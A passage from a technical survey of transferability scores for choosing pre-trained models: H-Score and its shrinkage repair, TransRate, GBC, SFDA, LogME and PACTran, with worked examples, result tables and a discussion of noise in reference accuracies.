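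The weak-dependence assumption is awkward because a good model's features depend strongly on the class. Ding and colleagues also object that people rarely train classifiers with a least-squares objective. The theory covers only linear probing, where linear layers are trained on top of a fixed backbone. Bao and colleagues state this limit and rely on experiments for anything beyond it.

H-Score did well in its original experiments. When classifiers were trained on 20,000 CIFAR-100 images using features from five layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50, log-loss fell almost linearly as H-Score rose. H-Score also ranked networks trained on eight indoor-scene tasks, such as depth estimation and object recognition. For both classification tasks, its top two networks were the same as in a ranking based on actually training the transfers. The indoor-scene test used 20,000 images and 2,048 features, or about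 ten images per feature.

### Linear maps and the ceiling

An invertible linear map of the features does not change H-Score. If $A$ is an invertible matrix and the new features are $Af(x)$, both covariance matrices pick up the same factors, which cancel:

$$\operatorname{tr}\left((A\Sigma_f A^\top)^{-1} A\Sigma_z A^\top\right) = \operatorname{tr}\left(A^{-\top}\Sigma_f^{-1}\Sigma_z A^\top\right) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_f^{-1}\Sigma_z\right).$$

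This is a sensible property for a score that predicts linear probing accuracy, because a new linear head can undo the map and reach the same best accuracy with either version of the features.

H-Score also can't exceed the smaller of $d$ and $C-1$, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is the number of classes. The class means, weighted by class size, average to the overall mean, so they can differ from it in at most $C-1$ independent directions. Each direction adds between 0 and 1 to the score, according to the share of its variance that lies between classes. The maximum is therefore 1 for a two-class task, and 99 for a 100-class task if the model has at least 99 features.

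Scores from tasks with different numbers of classes are therefore not comparable. In the indoor-scene experiment, the best network for depth had an H-Score of 2.24, while the worst for object recognition had 21.95. Depth had 16 classes because Bao and colleagues grouped the pixel values into 16 levels. They propose dividing H-Score by the highest score any features could reach on the target task, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The divisor is the same for every model on a given task, so dividing by it doesn't change their ranking.

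### Why H-Score fails with few images

Suppose the model in the four-image example had two more features. The first is 1 for image 1 and 0 for the rest, and the second is 1 for image 2 and 0 for the rest.

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

If the images are relabeled arbitrarily, so that images 1 and 4 are "cats" and images 2 and 3 are "dogs", feature 1 alone gets an H-Score of 0, since both class means are 5. But the combination 0.5 × feature 1 + 4 × feature 2 + 2 × feature 3 − 3.5 equals 1 for images 1 and 4 and 0 for images 2 and 3. This matches the labels perfectly, so the H-Score of the three features together reaches its maximum of 1. Any other labeling of these images can also be matched by some combination of the features.

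The same happens whenever $n$ images have $n-1$ independent features. H-Score then equals $C-1$ for every labelling, so it gives no information about the model.

The score is already inflated before that point. If someone shuffles the labels at random, the average H-Score over all shuffles is

$$\frac{d\,(C-1)}{n-1},$$

where $d$ counts the independent features. For the original example with one feature, the formula gives 1/3. The three ways of splitting the images into two pairs have scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, which do average 1/3.

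This explains H-Score's uneven results on the small five-class tasks of Nguyen and colleagues. With 250 images and the ResNet-18's 512 features, H-Score could equal its maximum of 4 on every task. With the ResNet-20's 64 features, shuffled labels would give an average of about 1.03, so the score could still reflect real differences between tasks. Medical datasets with a few hundred images have the same problem as the ResNet-18 tasks, which helps explain why H-Score is unstable on them.

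*Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021) shows the inflation on artificial data with ten classes and 1,000 features, half of them noise. With few samples, H-Score was about 75 times its value on a million samples.

### The shrinkage repair

The failure comes from inverting $\Sigma_f$. With few images, the estimated variance in some directions is far too small or exactly zero, and inverting a small variance turns it into a large weight. A pseudo-inverse, which skips the directions with zero variance, makes the calculation possible but doesn't correct the underestimated ones. Ibrahim and colleagues instead mix the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

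$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_f + \alpha\,\sigma I, \qquad H_\alpha(f) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_\alpha^{-1}\,(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_z\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the average variance of the features. The mixing weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and raising it pulls every direction's variance towards the average, which is called shrinkage. A 2004 formula by Ledoit and Wolf sets $\alpha$ from the data, without tuning, to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. The factor $1-\alpha$ on $\Sigma_z$ keeps the between-class part consistent with the total.

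In the example with three features, shrinkage restores a difference between the scores for real and arbitrary labels. After standardising each feature, as Ibrahim and colleagues do, and setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 for illustration, the score is 0.60 for the real labels and 0.29 for the arbitrary ones. Without shrinkage, both scores are 1. With shrinkage, however, an invertible linear map of the features can change the score, because the identity matrix weights all directions equally.

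Ibrahim and colleagues tested the repair mainly by varying the task. They used two networks pre-trained on ImageNet: a VGG19 (an older convolutional network) with 4,096 features and a ResNet-50 with 2,048. For each setting, they drew 50 small tasks from CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10. The balanced tasks had five classes with 50 images each. The imbalanced tasks had two classes, with 30 to 60 images in one and five times as many in the other. They measured accuracy after linear probing, trying 100 combinations of training settings for each task. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each score and accuracy.

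| Model | Target images | Classes | H-Score | Shrunk H-Score | LEEP | N-LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | balanced | -0.14 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | balanced | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | balanced | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | balanced | -0.29 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | imbalanced | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
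| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | imbalanced | -0.10 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | imbalanced | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | imbalanced | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Shrinkage raised the correlation by at least 0.67 in every row. The shrunk H-Score performed about as well as LogME, which did better in four of the eight settings. When Ibrahim and colleagues retrained most of the VGG19's layers on imbalanced tasks, shrinkage raised the correlation less, from 0.03 to 0.49, slightly below LEEP's 0.54.

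The imbalance was 5 to 1 in all of these tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues found that when it varies between tasks, NCE, LEEP and N-LEEP all rise as the classes become more unequal, because the labels have less entropy. For example, a source label that carries no information gives an NCE of -0.693 for two equal classes but -0.451 at 5 to 1. Plain accuracy also rises, so the scores can seem to predict it when both just follow the imbalance, as with the "bald" attribute in the experiments of Tran and colleagues. To correct for this, Ibrahim and colleagues divide each score by the entropy of the target labels and add 1. For NCE, the result runs from 0 for no information to 1 for a perfect match. The maximum H-Score depends only on the number of classes and features, not on how unequal the classes are.

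Their experiment with a varying number of classes is less convincing. They drew tasks with 2 to 100 classes and replaced accuracy with "relative accuracy", the gain over random guessing divided by the accuracy of random guessing. The shrunk score correlated with relative accuracy at 0.97 and 0.98 for the two models, while LEEP correlated at -0.95 for both. But relative accuracy equals $C$ times accuracy minus 1, so its maximum is $C-1$, the same as H-Score's. Both grow with the number of classes, which could produce a high correlation even if the score held no information about transfer. LEEP falls as classes are added, so the same effect would make its correlation negative.

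### Shrinkage alone did not fix model choice

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the choice between nine ImageNet models, using 50 images per class, which gave 5,000 images for CIFAR-100. The number of features ranges from 1,024 for MobileNet to 4,096 for VGG19. If all the features were independent, shuffled labels would give MobileNet an average H-Score of about 20 and VGG19 about 81, out of a possible 99. A model can therefore get a high score just because it has many features.

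To remove this advantage, they multiplied each model's features by a random matrix, which reduced them to 128 dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between images. The table gives the correlation with accuracy after linear probing.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| H-Score | -0.190 | 0.276 |
| Shrunk H-Score | 0.024 | 0.277 |
| Shrunk H-Score, 128 dimensions | 0.859 | 0.939 |
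| NCE | 0.825 | 0.938 |
| LEEP | 0.839 | 0.936 |
| N-LEEP | 0.852 | 0.938 |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the projection. Ibrahim and colleagues do not report the projection without shrinkage, but with 5,000 images for 128 dimensions, shrinkage has little to correct. Anyone comparing models of different widths should therefore project their features to a common dimension first. With only nine models, the small lead over NCE, LEEP and N-LEEP is not evidence that the repaired score is better.

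The repaired score is also faster to compute than the original H-Score. For 500 images, 5,000 features and 50 classes, its implementation took 0.37 seconds, compared with 9.7 seconds for the original. It saves time by inverting a matrix with one row per image instead of one per feature.

### TransRate, GBC and SFDA

Three later scores also reward well-separated classes, and all three are still used as baselines. Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) computed them alongside both versions of H-Score on chest X-rays in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*.

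**TransRate** measures how much less space the features take to store once the labels are known. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, use the coding rate, an estimate of the information needed to store the features to within a small error $\epsilon$. For a matrix $Z$ whose columns are the feature vectors of $n$ images, after subtracting the overall mean, it is

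$$R(Z) = \tfrac12 \log\det\left(I + \tfrac{1}{n\epsilon} ZZ^\top\right).$$

TransRate is the coding rate of all the images minus the average coding rate within the classes, weighted by class size. It is high when the features vary widely overall but each class is compact. The basic formula needs no matrix inverse, so it works when features outnumber images. But to compare different models, Huang and colleagues add a projection built from the inverse covariance and the class means, both of which H-Score also uses.

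TransRate can be 0 even when two classes are clearly separate, because its formula measures each class's spread around the overall mean, not around the class's own mean. In the one-feature example, the cats, the dogs and the whole set all have a mean squared distance of 10 from the overall mean, so their coding rates are equal and TransRate is 0.

The evidence on TransRate conflicts. Huang and colleagues tested seven ImageNet models with CIFAR-100 as the target and found that TransRate ranked them better than LEEP, NCE and H-Score did. Ibrahim and colleagues tested nine models and found that TransRate's correlation with accuracy was -0.204 on CIFAR-100 and 0.311 on CIFAR-10.

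**GBC**, the Gaussian Bhattacharyya Coefficient, measures the overlap between each pair of classes. *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* reduces the features to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis and models each class as a normal distribution. The score is minus the sum of the overlaps. In the one-feature example, the overlap between cats and dogs is $e^{-2.25}$, or about 0.105. The sum counts each pair twice, so GBC is -0.21. Pairs of classes that are far apart add almost nothing, so the score depends mostly on classes that are easy to confuse. GBC gives each class a single variance for all directions instead of estimating a full covariance matrix, so it needs fewer images.

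On eight target datasets and nine ImageNet architectures, with accuracy measured after full fine-tuning, GBC had an average weighted tau of 0.47 and H-Score had 0.22. The best model was in GBC's top three on seven datasets and in H-Score's top three on three. The comparison slightly favours GBC, because its 64 dimensions and single variance were chosen using tests on CIFAR-10, one of the eight datasets.

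**SFDA**, Self-challenging Fisher Discriminant Analysis, tries to imitate what full fine-tuning does to the features. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Models Are Equal*, first project the features onto the directions that best separate the classes relative to the spread within them. There are at most $C-1$ such directions, for the same reason that H-Score has its ceiling. A simple classifier then gives each image a probability $p$ of belonging to its correct class. The next step makes the problem harder by replacing each feature vector $x$ with

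$$p\,x + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{other}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is the mean of all the images from other classes. Images that were hard to classify move furthest towards the wrong classes. SFDA repeats the projection and classification on these altered features and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities for the correct labels.

Shao and colleagues compared SFDA with LEEP, N-LEEP and LogME on 11 ImageNet models and 11 target datasets, using full fine-tuning. SFDA had the highest weighted tau on eight datasets and averaged 0.71, against 0.61 for N-LEEP. Without the step that makes the problem harder, its average was 0.65, so the projection and classifier account for much of its performance. The comparison did not include H-Score, and Shao and colleagues left the study of out-of-distribution use for future work.

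## A score from Bayesian regression: LogME

LogME measures how well a linear regression can predict the target labels from a model's features. It averages the fit over all possible weights, while H-Score relies on a similar fit but uses only the best weights, which can match any labels when there are about as many features as images. In Bayesian statistics, the averaged fit is called the evidence, and LogME is short for "logarithm of maximum evidence".

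### The regression model

You and colleagues build the model in four steps.

1. Run the $n$ target images through the backbone and stack their features in a matrix $F$, with one row per image and one column for each of the $d$ features.
2. For each class, write the labels as a vector $y$ that has a 1 for every image of the class and a 0 for every other image. This is called one-hot coding. Each class then gets its own regression.
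3. Assume that each label is a weighted sum of the image's features plus normally distributed noise with variance $1/\beta$.
4. Assume that, before anyone sees the labels, each weight follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\alpha$. This distribution is the prior.

In symbols, with $f_i$ for the features of image $i$ and $w$ for the weights,

$$w \sim \mathcal N(0,\ \alpha^{-1}I), \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal N(w^\top f_i,\ \beta^{-1}).$$

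The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are precisions, meaning inverse variances. A large $\alpha$ keeps the weights close to 0, and a large $\beta$ means the labels lie close to the regression's predictions.

The evidence is the probability density of the observed labels, averaged over all weights in proportion to the prior:

$$p(y|F,\alpha,\beta) = \int p(w|\alpha)\,p(y|F,w,\beta)\,dw.$$

Because both distributions are normal, the integral has an exact solution. Its logarithm is

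$$\mathcal L(\alpha,\beta) = \tfrac n2\ln\beta + \tfrac d2\ln\alpha - \tfrac n2\ln 2\pi - \tfrac\beta2\lVert Fm-y\rVert^2 - \tfrac\alpha2 m^\top m - \tfrac12\ln|A|,$$

$$A = \alpha I + \beta F^\top F, \qquad m = \beta A^{-1}F^\top y.$$

Here $m$ is the most probable set of weights given the labels. The formula subtracts one term for prediction errors and another for large weights. The two remaining terms that involve the weights, $\tfrac d2\ln\alpha - \tfrac12\ln|A|$, sum to at most 0. This sum becomes more negative as the labels narrow down the plausible weights, so a fit that needs finely tuned weights has lower evidence than one that works for many weights.

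The precisions still need values, and LogME uses the ones that maximise the evidence. It starts from $\alpha=\beta=1$ and repeats these updates, which You and colleagues take from work by Gull in 1989:

$$\gamma = \sum_{i=1}^d \frac{\beta\sigma_i}{\alpha+\beta\sigma_i}, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \frac{\gamma}{m^\top m}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \frac{n-\gamma}{\lVert Fm-y\rVert^2}.$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F^\top F$, which measure how strongly the features vary in each direction. The sum $\gamma$ is roughly the number of weights that the data determine, as opposed to the prior. Each class $k$ gets its own maximum $\mathcal L_k$, and the final score is the evidence per image, averaged over the $C$ classes:

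$$\text{LogME} = \frac1C\sum_{k=1}^C \frac{\mathcal L_k}{n}.$$

A density can be greater than 1, so LogME can be positive, unlike NCE and LEEP.

### The one-feature example

In the H-Score example, two cats had the feature values 1 and 3 and two dogs had 7 and 9. Subtracting the mean gives -4, -2, 2 and 4. The dog labels are (0, 0, 1, 1), so $F^\top F$ is 40 and $F^\top y$ is 6.

With $\alpha=\beta=1$, $A$ is 41, the weight $m$ is 6/41 = 0.146 and $\gamma$ is 40/41 = 0.976. The first update gives $\alpha=45.6$ and $\beta=2.75$. Further updates converge to $\alpha=75$ and $\beta=2.73$, with a weight of 0.089. The log evidence is then -4.118, or -1.03 per image. The cat labels mirror the dog labels and give the same value, so LogME is -1.03.

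If the labels are instead cat, dog, dog, cat, $F^\top y$ is 0 for both classes. The best weight is 0, $\alpha$ grows without limit, and the score is -1.07. H-Score falls from 0.9 to 0 under the same change.

The gap of 0.04 in LogME is tiny. For each class, the evidence for the feature is only about 1.19 times as high with the real labels as with the arbitrary ones. One reason is that four images give little information about a model. They split into two pairs in only three ways, so a useless feature would fit the real split best a third of the time.

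The other reason is that the regression has no intercept, a constant that shifts all the predictions up or down. The centred feature averages 0, so the predictions also average 0, while the labels average 0.5, and the model has to treat that difference as noise. Subtracting 0.5 from every label would give scores of -0.13 for the real labels and -0.73 for the arbitrary ones, making the evidence per class about 11 times as high for the real labels.

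A small gap between LogME scores means more in a large dataset, because LogME divides the log evidence by the number of images. With 5,000 images, a gap of 0.04 is a difference of 200 in the log evidence. That would be overwhelming evidence under the regression model, though it would not guarantee better accuracy after full fine-tuning.

### Why the evidence penalises flexible fits

Maximum likelihood scores a model by its single best set of weights. Adding a feature can never make that fit worse, because the feature's weight can be set to 0. It can lower the evidence, though, because the evidence is a probability density over all possible label vectors and must integrate to 1. A model flexible enough to fit any labels has to spread its density over all of them, which leaves little for the observed labels.

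In an extreme case, each of the four images has its own feature, which is 1 for that image and 0 for the others. These features can match any labels, so H-Score is always 1, its maximum. LogME is -1.07 for every split of the images into two pairs, the same score as a model with no features.

In the case of a single feature, the point at which LogME ignores it has a simple form. The maximum has a finite $\alpha$ only if

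$$\frac{(F^\top y)^2}{F^\top F} > \frac{y^\top y}{n}.$$

The left side is the part of the labels' sum of squares that the feature can explain. A feature in a random direction would explain $1/n$ of the sum of squares on average, and a feature raises the LogME score only when it explains more than that. With four images the threshold is 25%, and the centred feature explains 45% of the sum of squares for the real labels.

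The value for useless features is also a floor, because sending $\alpha$ to infinity always switches the features off. With $C$ equally common classes, the floor is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{C}{2\pi}-\tfrac12.$$

The LogME of useless features rises from -1.07 for two classes to 0.88 for 100, because one-hot vectors with more classes have a larger share of zeros and are easier to predict as numbers. This explains why DomainNet, with 345 classes, can have a higher LogME than PACS despite being harder. Useless features would score at least 1.50 on DomainNet, where the ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 1.590. Comparing models on one target dataset avoids the problem, because this minimum is the same for all of them.

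### Scaling, rotation and shifts

Multiplying all the features by the same number leaves LogME unchanged. If the centred values in the example were ten times larger, the best $\alpha$ would go from 75 to 7,500 and the score would stay at -1.03. Rotating the feature vectors has no effect either, because the prior is the same in every direction.

Other linear maps can change the LogME score. Stretching only one feature lets the regression use that feature with a smaller weight, and smaller weights are more probable under the prior. Such stretching does not change H-Score.

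Shifting the features also changes LogME, because the published algorithm neither centres them nor adds an intercept. The usage example in the code repository of You and colleagues passes the features to the fitting function unchanged. On the original values 1, 3, 7 and 9, LogME is -0.75 instead of -1.03, although H-Score is 0.9 either way. A line through the origin can fit the dog labels well, with predictions of about 0.11, 0.33, 0.77 and 1.00. It can't fit the cat labels, which fall as the feature rises, so the score for that class stays at the floor of -1.07.

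In this example, the shift changes the score about seven times as much as replacing the real labels with arbitrary ones did. The effect is probably smaller for real networks, because some combination of their thousands of features may act as a constant. Centring both the features and the one-hot labels would remove the effect, while centring the features alone causes the mismatch seen above.

### What it costs to treat classes as numbers

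LogME treats a class label as a number with normal noise around it. This is not accurate, but You et al. assume it because the integral has no exact solution when the labels follow a distribution over categories. The resulting squared-error penalty applies even to predictions that are too far on the correct side. For an image whose label is 1, a prediction of 2 is penalized as much as a prediction of 0.

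Suppose the second dog in the example had a feature value of 29 instead of 9. The cats, at 1 and 3, would be just as easy to separate from the dogs, at 7 and 29. But a straight line fits the labels 0 and 1 less well when one point is so far from the others, and LogME on the uncentred values drops from -0.75 to -0.95. The change would not hurt a classifier trained with log-loss, because log-loss keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident.

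The separate regressions also don't account for each image belonging to exactly one class, so their predictions don't have to lie between 0 and 1 or add up to 1. LogME then averages over classes, which gives a class with ten images the same weight in the final score as one with a thousand.

Ding and colleagues criticize H-Score's least-squares objective and make the same criticism of LogME, but they accept that averaging over the weights makes LogME less prone to overfitting.

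### Convergence and speed

Updating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ amounts to a search over one number, because $m$ and $\gamma$ depend only on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. In the example, the ratio starts at 1, reaches 16.6, 22.5 and 25.1 in the first three updates, and converges to 27.5. The score settles sooner, at -1.035 after one update compared with a final value of -1.030. You et al. found that the iteration took no more than three rounds in practice. The iteration doesn't always reach a finite answer, as the arbitrary labels show, but the evidence still approaches the floor in such cases, so a program can stop when the score stops changing.

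A direct implementation would invert the $d \times d$ matrix $A$ in every round for every class. For 1,000 features, 10,000 images and 1,000 classes, You and colleagues put the cost at about $10^{13}$ operations, which would take about as long as fine-tuning. They avoid this by decomposing $F^\top F$ once, into $V\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,V^\top$. Changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$ then only changes the diagonal part:

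$$m = \beta\,V\left(\Lambda^{-1}\left(V^\top(F^\top y)\right)\right), \qquad \Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(\alpha+\beta\sigma).$$

Evaluating the brackets from the innermost outwards means that each step multiplies a matrix by a vector rather than by another matrix. The total number of operations falls from the order of $Cd^3 + nCd^2$ to $Cd^2 + nCd + d^3 + nd^2$, a factor of about 500 for the sizes above.

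In the LogME paper's timing test on aircraft photographs, the regression took only 13 of LogME's 50 seconds. LogME used 53 megabytes of memory, compared with 6.3 gigabytes for full fine-tuning. For a language model, the speedup was smaller (1,157 seconds for LogME against 100,200 for fine-tuning) because extracting the features alone took 1,130 seconds.

The decomposition can still be a large part of the work on a small dataset. Ding and colleagues counted operations for tasks with two to nine classes and ten images per class. LogME needed 129 billion operations, compared with 190 billion for extracting the features. The matrix $F^\top F$ has one row per feature, regardless of the number of images. When there are fewer images than features, decomposing the smaller matrix $FF^\top$ gives the same non-zero eigenvalues with much less computation.

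### The first experiments

Kaichao You and colleagues first tested LogME in 2021 on ten convolutional ImageNet models: three ResNets, three DenseNets, two versions of Inception and two small networks for phones. The nine target datasets covered aircraft, birds, cars, pets, textures, scenes and general objects. Reference accuracies came from full fine-tuning. The table gives weighted tau, the accuracy of the model LogME ranked first, and the accuracy of the best model in the pool.

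| Target dataset | Weighted tau | Accuracy of LogME's top model (%) | Best accuracy in the pool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.54 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Birdsnap | 0.67 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Caltech | 0.70 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Cars | 0.65 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.78 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.79 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.48 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| Pets | 0.58 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.86 | 66.0 | 66.0 |

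LogME ranked the best model first on six of the nine datasets, and its top choice was on average 0.34 points less accurate than the best model. But the best model was always either Inception v3 or ResNet-152, and so was LogME's choice. Always using Inception v3 would have lost 0.30 points on average. Nobody could have known that in advance, but LogME had little room to improve on a fixed choice with this pool of models.

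The paper reports a weighted tau for LogME that is higher than LEEP's on eight datasets and higher than NCE's on seven. These comparisons are unreliable because, as You and colleagues write in the notes to their code, bugs affected the paper's LEEP and NCE results. They link to corrected results there.

One of the LogME scores is also in doubt. The paper reports a LogME of 0.953 for Inception v3 on Aircraft, the highest in the pool. The sample output in the repository lists it as 0.940, which would rank it eighth, while the other nine models' scores match the paper. With the lower value, plain Kendall's tau on Aircraft would drop from 0.38 to 0.07, and ResNet-152, which is 3.5 points less accurate, would have the highest LogME. The notes don't explain the difference, but image size is one possible cause, since Inception v3 was designed for larger images than the other networks.

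You and colleagues also ran tests that NCE and LEEP could not be used for. On Aircraft, LogME correctly ranked four self-supervised models whose accuracies ranged from 81.7% to 88.1%, although their LogME scores ranged only from 0.934 to 0.950. A random ordering would be correct one time in 24. On dSprites, where the task is to predict the size, angle and position of simple shapes, weighted tau was 0.84 for the ten ImageNet models. The last test used up to eight language models on seven text tasks, with accuracies that Hugging Face had published. Weighted tau ranged from 0.53 to 1, and the three tasks with a perfect ranking had only four models each.

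They also tested ranking the models by linear-probing accuracy, but only on Caltech. There, it predicted full fine-tuning accuracy less well than LogME did, even after they tuned the head's penalty on large weights, though later results from Ding and colleagues point the other way. Training one head with a single setting took three times as long as computing LogME.

### PACTran

Ding and colleagues designed the PACTran family of scores to keep LogME's protection against overfitting while replacing its squared error with the log-loss used to train classifiers. The scores come from PAC-Bayesian theory, which gives upper limits on a classifier's expected loss on new data.

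The theory considers a probability distribution over possible heads. A prior $P$ is fixed before anyone sees the target dataset, and a second distribution $Q$ may depend on the data. With high probability over the choice of training images,

$$L(Q) \ \le\ \hat L(Q) + \frac1\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \text{constant}.$$

For a head drawn from $Q$, $L(Q)$ is the average loss on new images and $\hat L(Q)$ is the average loss on the training images. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior, and $\lambda$ is usually proportional to the number of training images. The guarantee is therefore weaker when $Q$ has to move far from the prior to fit the training images.

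For every prior and loss, one choice of $Q$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible. Ding and colleagues show that the minimum, leaving out the constant, is

$$-\frac1\lambda\ln\int P(h)\,e^{-\lambda\hat L(h)}\,dh,$$

where $h$ stands for a head. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $\lambda$ is the number of images, this is minus the log evidence per image. LogME has the same form, with a normal prior and a squared error. The guarantee doesn't carry over to LogME, however, because LogME chooses $\alpha$ using the same labels, and the theorem requires a prior that doesn't depend on them.

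With log-loss the integral has no exact solution, so each version of PACTran approximates it. PACTran-Dirichlet and PACTran-Gamma keep LEEP's approach of translating source labels, or N-LEEP's clusters, into target labels. They average over possible translation tables instead of using a single estimate. PACTran-Gaussian works on the features, as LogME does, and trains a linear head with weights $\theta_*$. With $\sigma_0^2$ for the variance of the prior, its score is

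$$\hat L(\theta_*) + \frac{\lVert\theta_*\rVert^2}{2\lambda\sigma_0^2} + \frac{Cd}{2\lambda}\ln\left(1+\frac{\lambda\sigma_0^2}{Cd}\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\hat L(\theta_*)\right).$$

A lower value predicts better transfer. The first term is the training loss, and the second penalises large weights. The third depends on the curvature of the loss, measured by the trace of its matrix of second derivatives. This curvature is large when small changes to the head's weights would sharply increase the loss, which suggests that the head has fitted details of a few images.

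Ding and colleagues tested the scores on very small samples, with 2, 5 or 10 images per class on average and at least 20 in total. They used nine target datasets and 16 candidate ResNet-50s, including supervised, self-supervised and generative models. They compared the scores with test error after full fine-tuning. The table gives Kendall's tau, averaged over the datasets and five random samples of each.

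| Score | 2 images per class | 5 images per class | 10 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.233 |
| H-Score | 0.235 | 0.224 | 0.313 |
| N-LEEP | 0.401 | 0.476 | 0.497 |
| Linear head, penalised training loss | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.174 |
| Linear head, validation error | 0.374 | 0.420 | 0.480 |
| PACTran-Gaussian, fixed settings | 0.654 | 0.673 | 0.641 |

PACTran-Gaussian did far better than LogME, especially on tasks with two to nine classes, where its correlation was 0.51 to 0.53 and LogME's was at most 0.08. The versions of PACTran that used N-LEEP's clusters did about as well as N-LEEP.

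The results don't suggest that squared error was LogME's main problem. The penalised training loss in the table consists of the first two terms of PACTran-Gaussian, so it uses log-loss, yet it did slightly worse than LogME at every sample size. The large improvement came with the curvature term. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Ding and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty differently for the two scores.

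Simply training a linear head on half of the sample and measuring its error on the other half also beat LogME here, with a correlation at least twice as high at every sample size. This conflicts with the earlier result on Caltech, but that test used a different pool and much more data.

PACTran-Gaussian requires choosing the variance of the prior and the strength of the penalty, whereas LogME sets its precisions automatically. In a second test, Ding and colleagues ranked 108 models that answer questions about images, using settings found by a search, which differed from the fixed values in the table. PACTran-Gaussian's lead was smaller in this test. With 200 examples, its correlation over all the models was 0.582, compared with 0.528 for the validation error of a linear head, 0.508 for LEEP and 0.397 for LogME. With 40 examples, LEEP was slightly ahead, at 0.471 against 0.451.

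## How a ranking is checked against measured accuracy

To check a transferability score, researchers adapt every model in the candidate pool, measure each one's accuracy, and compare the ranking by score with the ranking by accuracy. The result depends on how carefully they measure accuracy and how they define agreement between the rankings. They also need a simple baseline, such as sorting the models by size, because a high correlation means little if the baseline does as well.

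### Obtaining the reference accuracies

Researchers usually train each model with several combinations of settings, keep the combination that does best on validation images, and then measure its accuracy on separate test images.

Studies differ in how many hyperparameter settings they try. The standard benchmark that Singh and colleagues describe tries four learning rates with five weight decays, or 20 combinations for each model and dataset. Claßen and colleagues ran 50 trials of an automatic search for each model-dataset pair. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, did a grid search but trained all the models with the same initial learning rate, 0.0001. This saves many runs, but an architecture that needs a different rate would rank too low.

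The check should use the same adaptation method that the user plans to use. Agostinelli and colleagues fine-tune the whole model, while Dong and colleagues train only a linear head.

How well a score appears to rank models also depends on the measure it is compared with. Sorkhei and colleagues computed the share of a model's accuracy that comes from pre-training, $(T - T_0)/T$, where $T$ is the model's accuracy and $T_0$ is the accuracy of the same architecture trained from random weights. Across 11 architectures on CIFAR-100, the weighted tau of NCE was 0.90 against ordinary accuracy and -0.79 against this relative gain. Ordinary accuracy is the right reference for choosing a model, because the user wants high accuracy wherever it comes from.

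### Noise in the reference

A reference accuracy is an estimate that changes with the random seed, the training images and the test images. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ test images, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

The breast ultrasound dataset of Claßen and colleagues has 156 test images. Their ImageNet model ranked first with 138 correct, or 88.5%, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Models pre-trained on blood cells, retinal scans and abdominal CT slices tied behind it with 134 correct each. Some of the error cancels in the comparison because all the models were tested on the same images, but the ImageNet model's lead is still only four images.

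Claßen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on two random samples, each with 5% of the training images. On breast ultrasound, the blood-cell model ranked 3rd, 6th or 10th depending on which training images they used. The rankings also changed when they measured performance by AUROC, which for two classes is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one. A model pre-trained on colon tissue came second on one measure and eleventh on the other.

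Noise in the measured accuracies limits how well any score can agree with them. Suppose two models truly differ by half a point, and each measured accuracy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a point. The measured order will be wrong about 24% of the time, and a score that ranks the two models correctly will then appear to be wrong. The problem is worst when all the models do well. On the blood-cell dataset, every model Claßen and colleagues tested had an AUROC between 0.997 and 0.999, so the ranking depends on differences in the third decimal place.

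Repeating the whole reference measurement with new seeds would give a rough idea of how closely any score's ranking can be expected to match the reference ranking. If two reference rankings of the same pool agree poorly with each other, a low correlation for a score is only weak evidence against that score.

### Baselines a score should beat

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) baseline classifies each image by the labels of the images most similar to it. Sorkhei and colleagues compute it in four steps.

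1. Run the target training images through the backbone and store the features.
2. Split the images into a part with 80% and a part with 20%.
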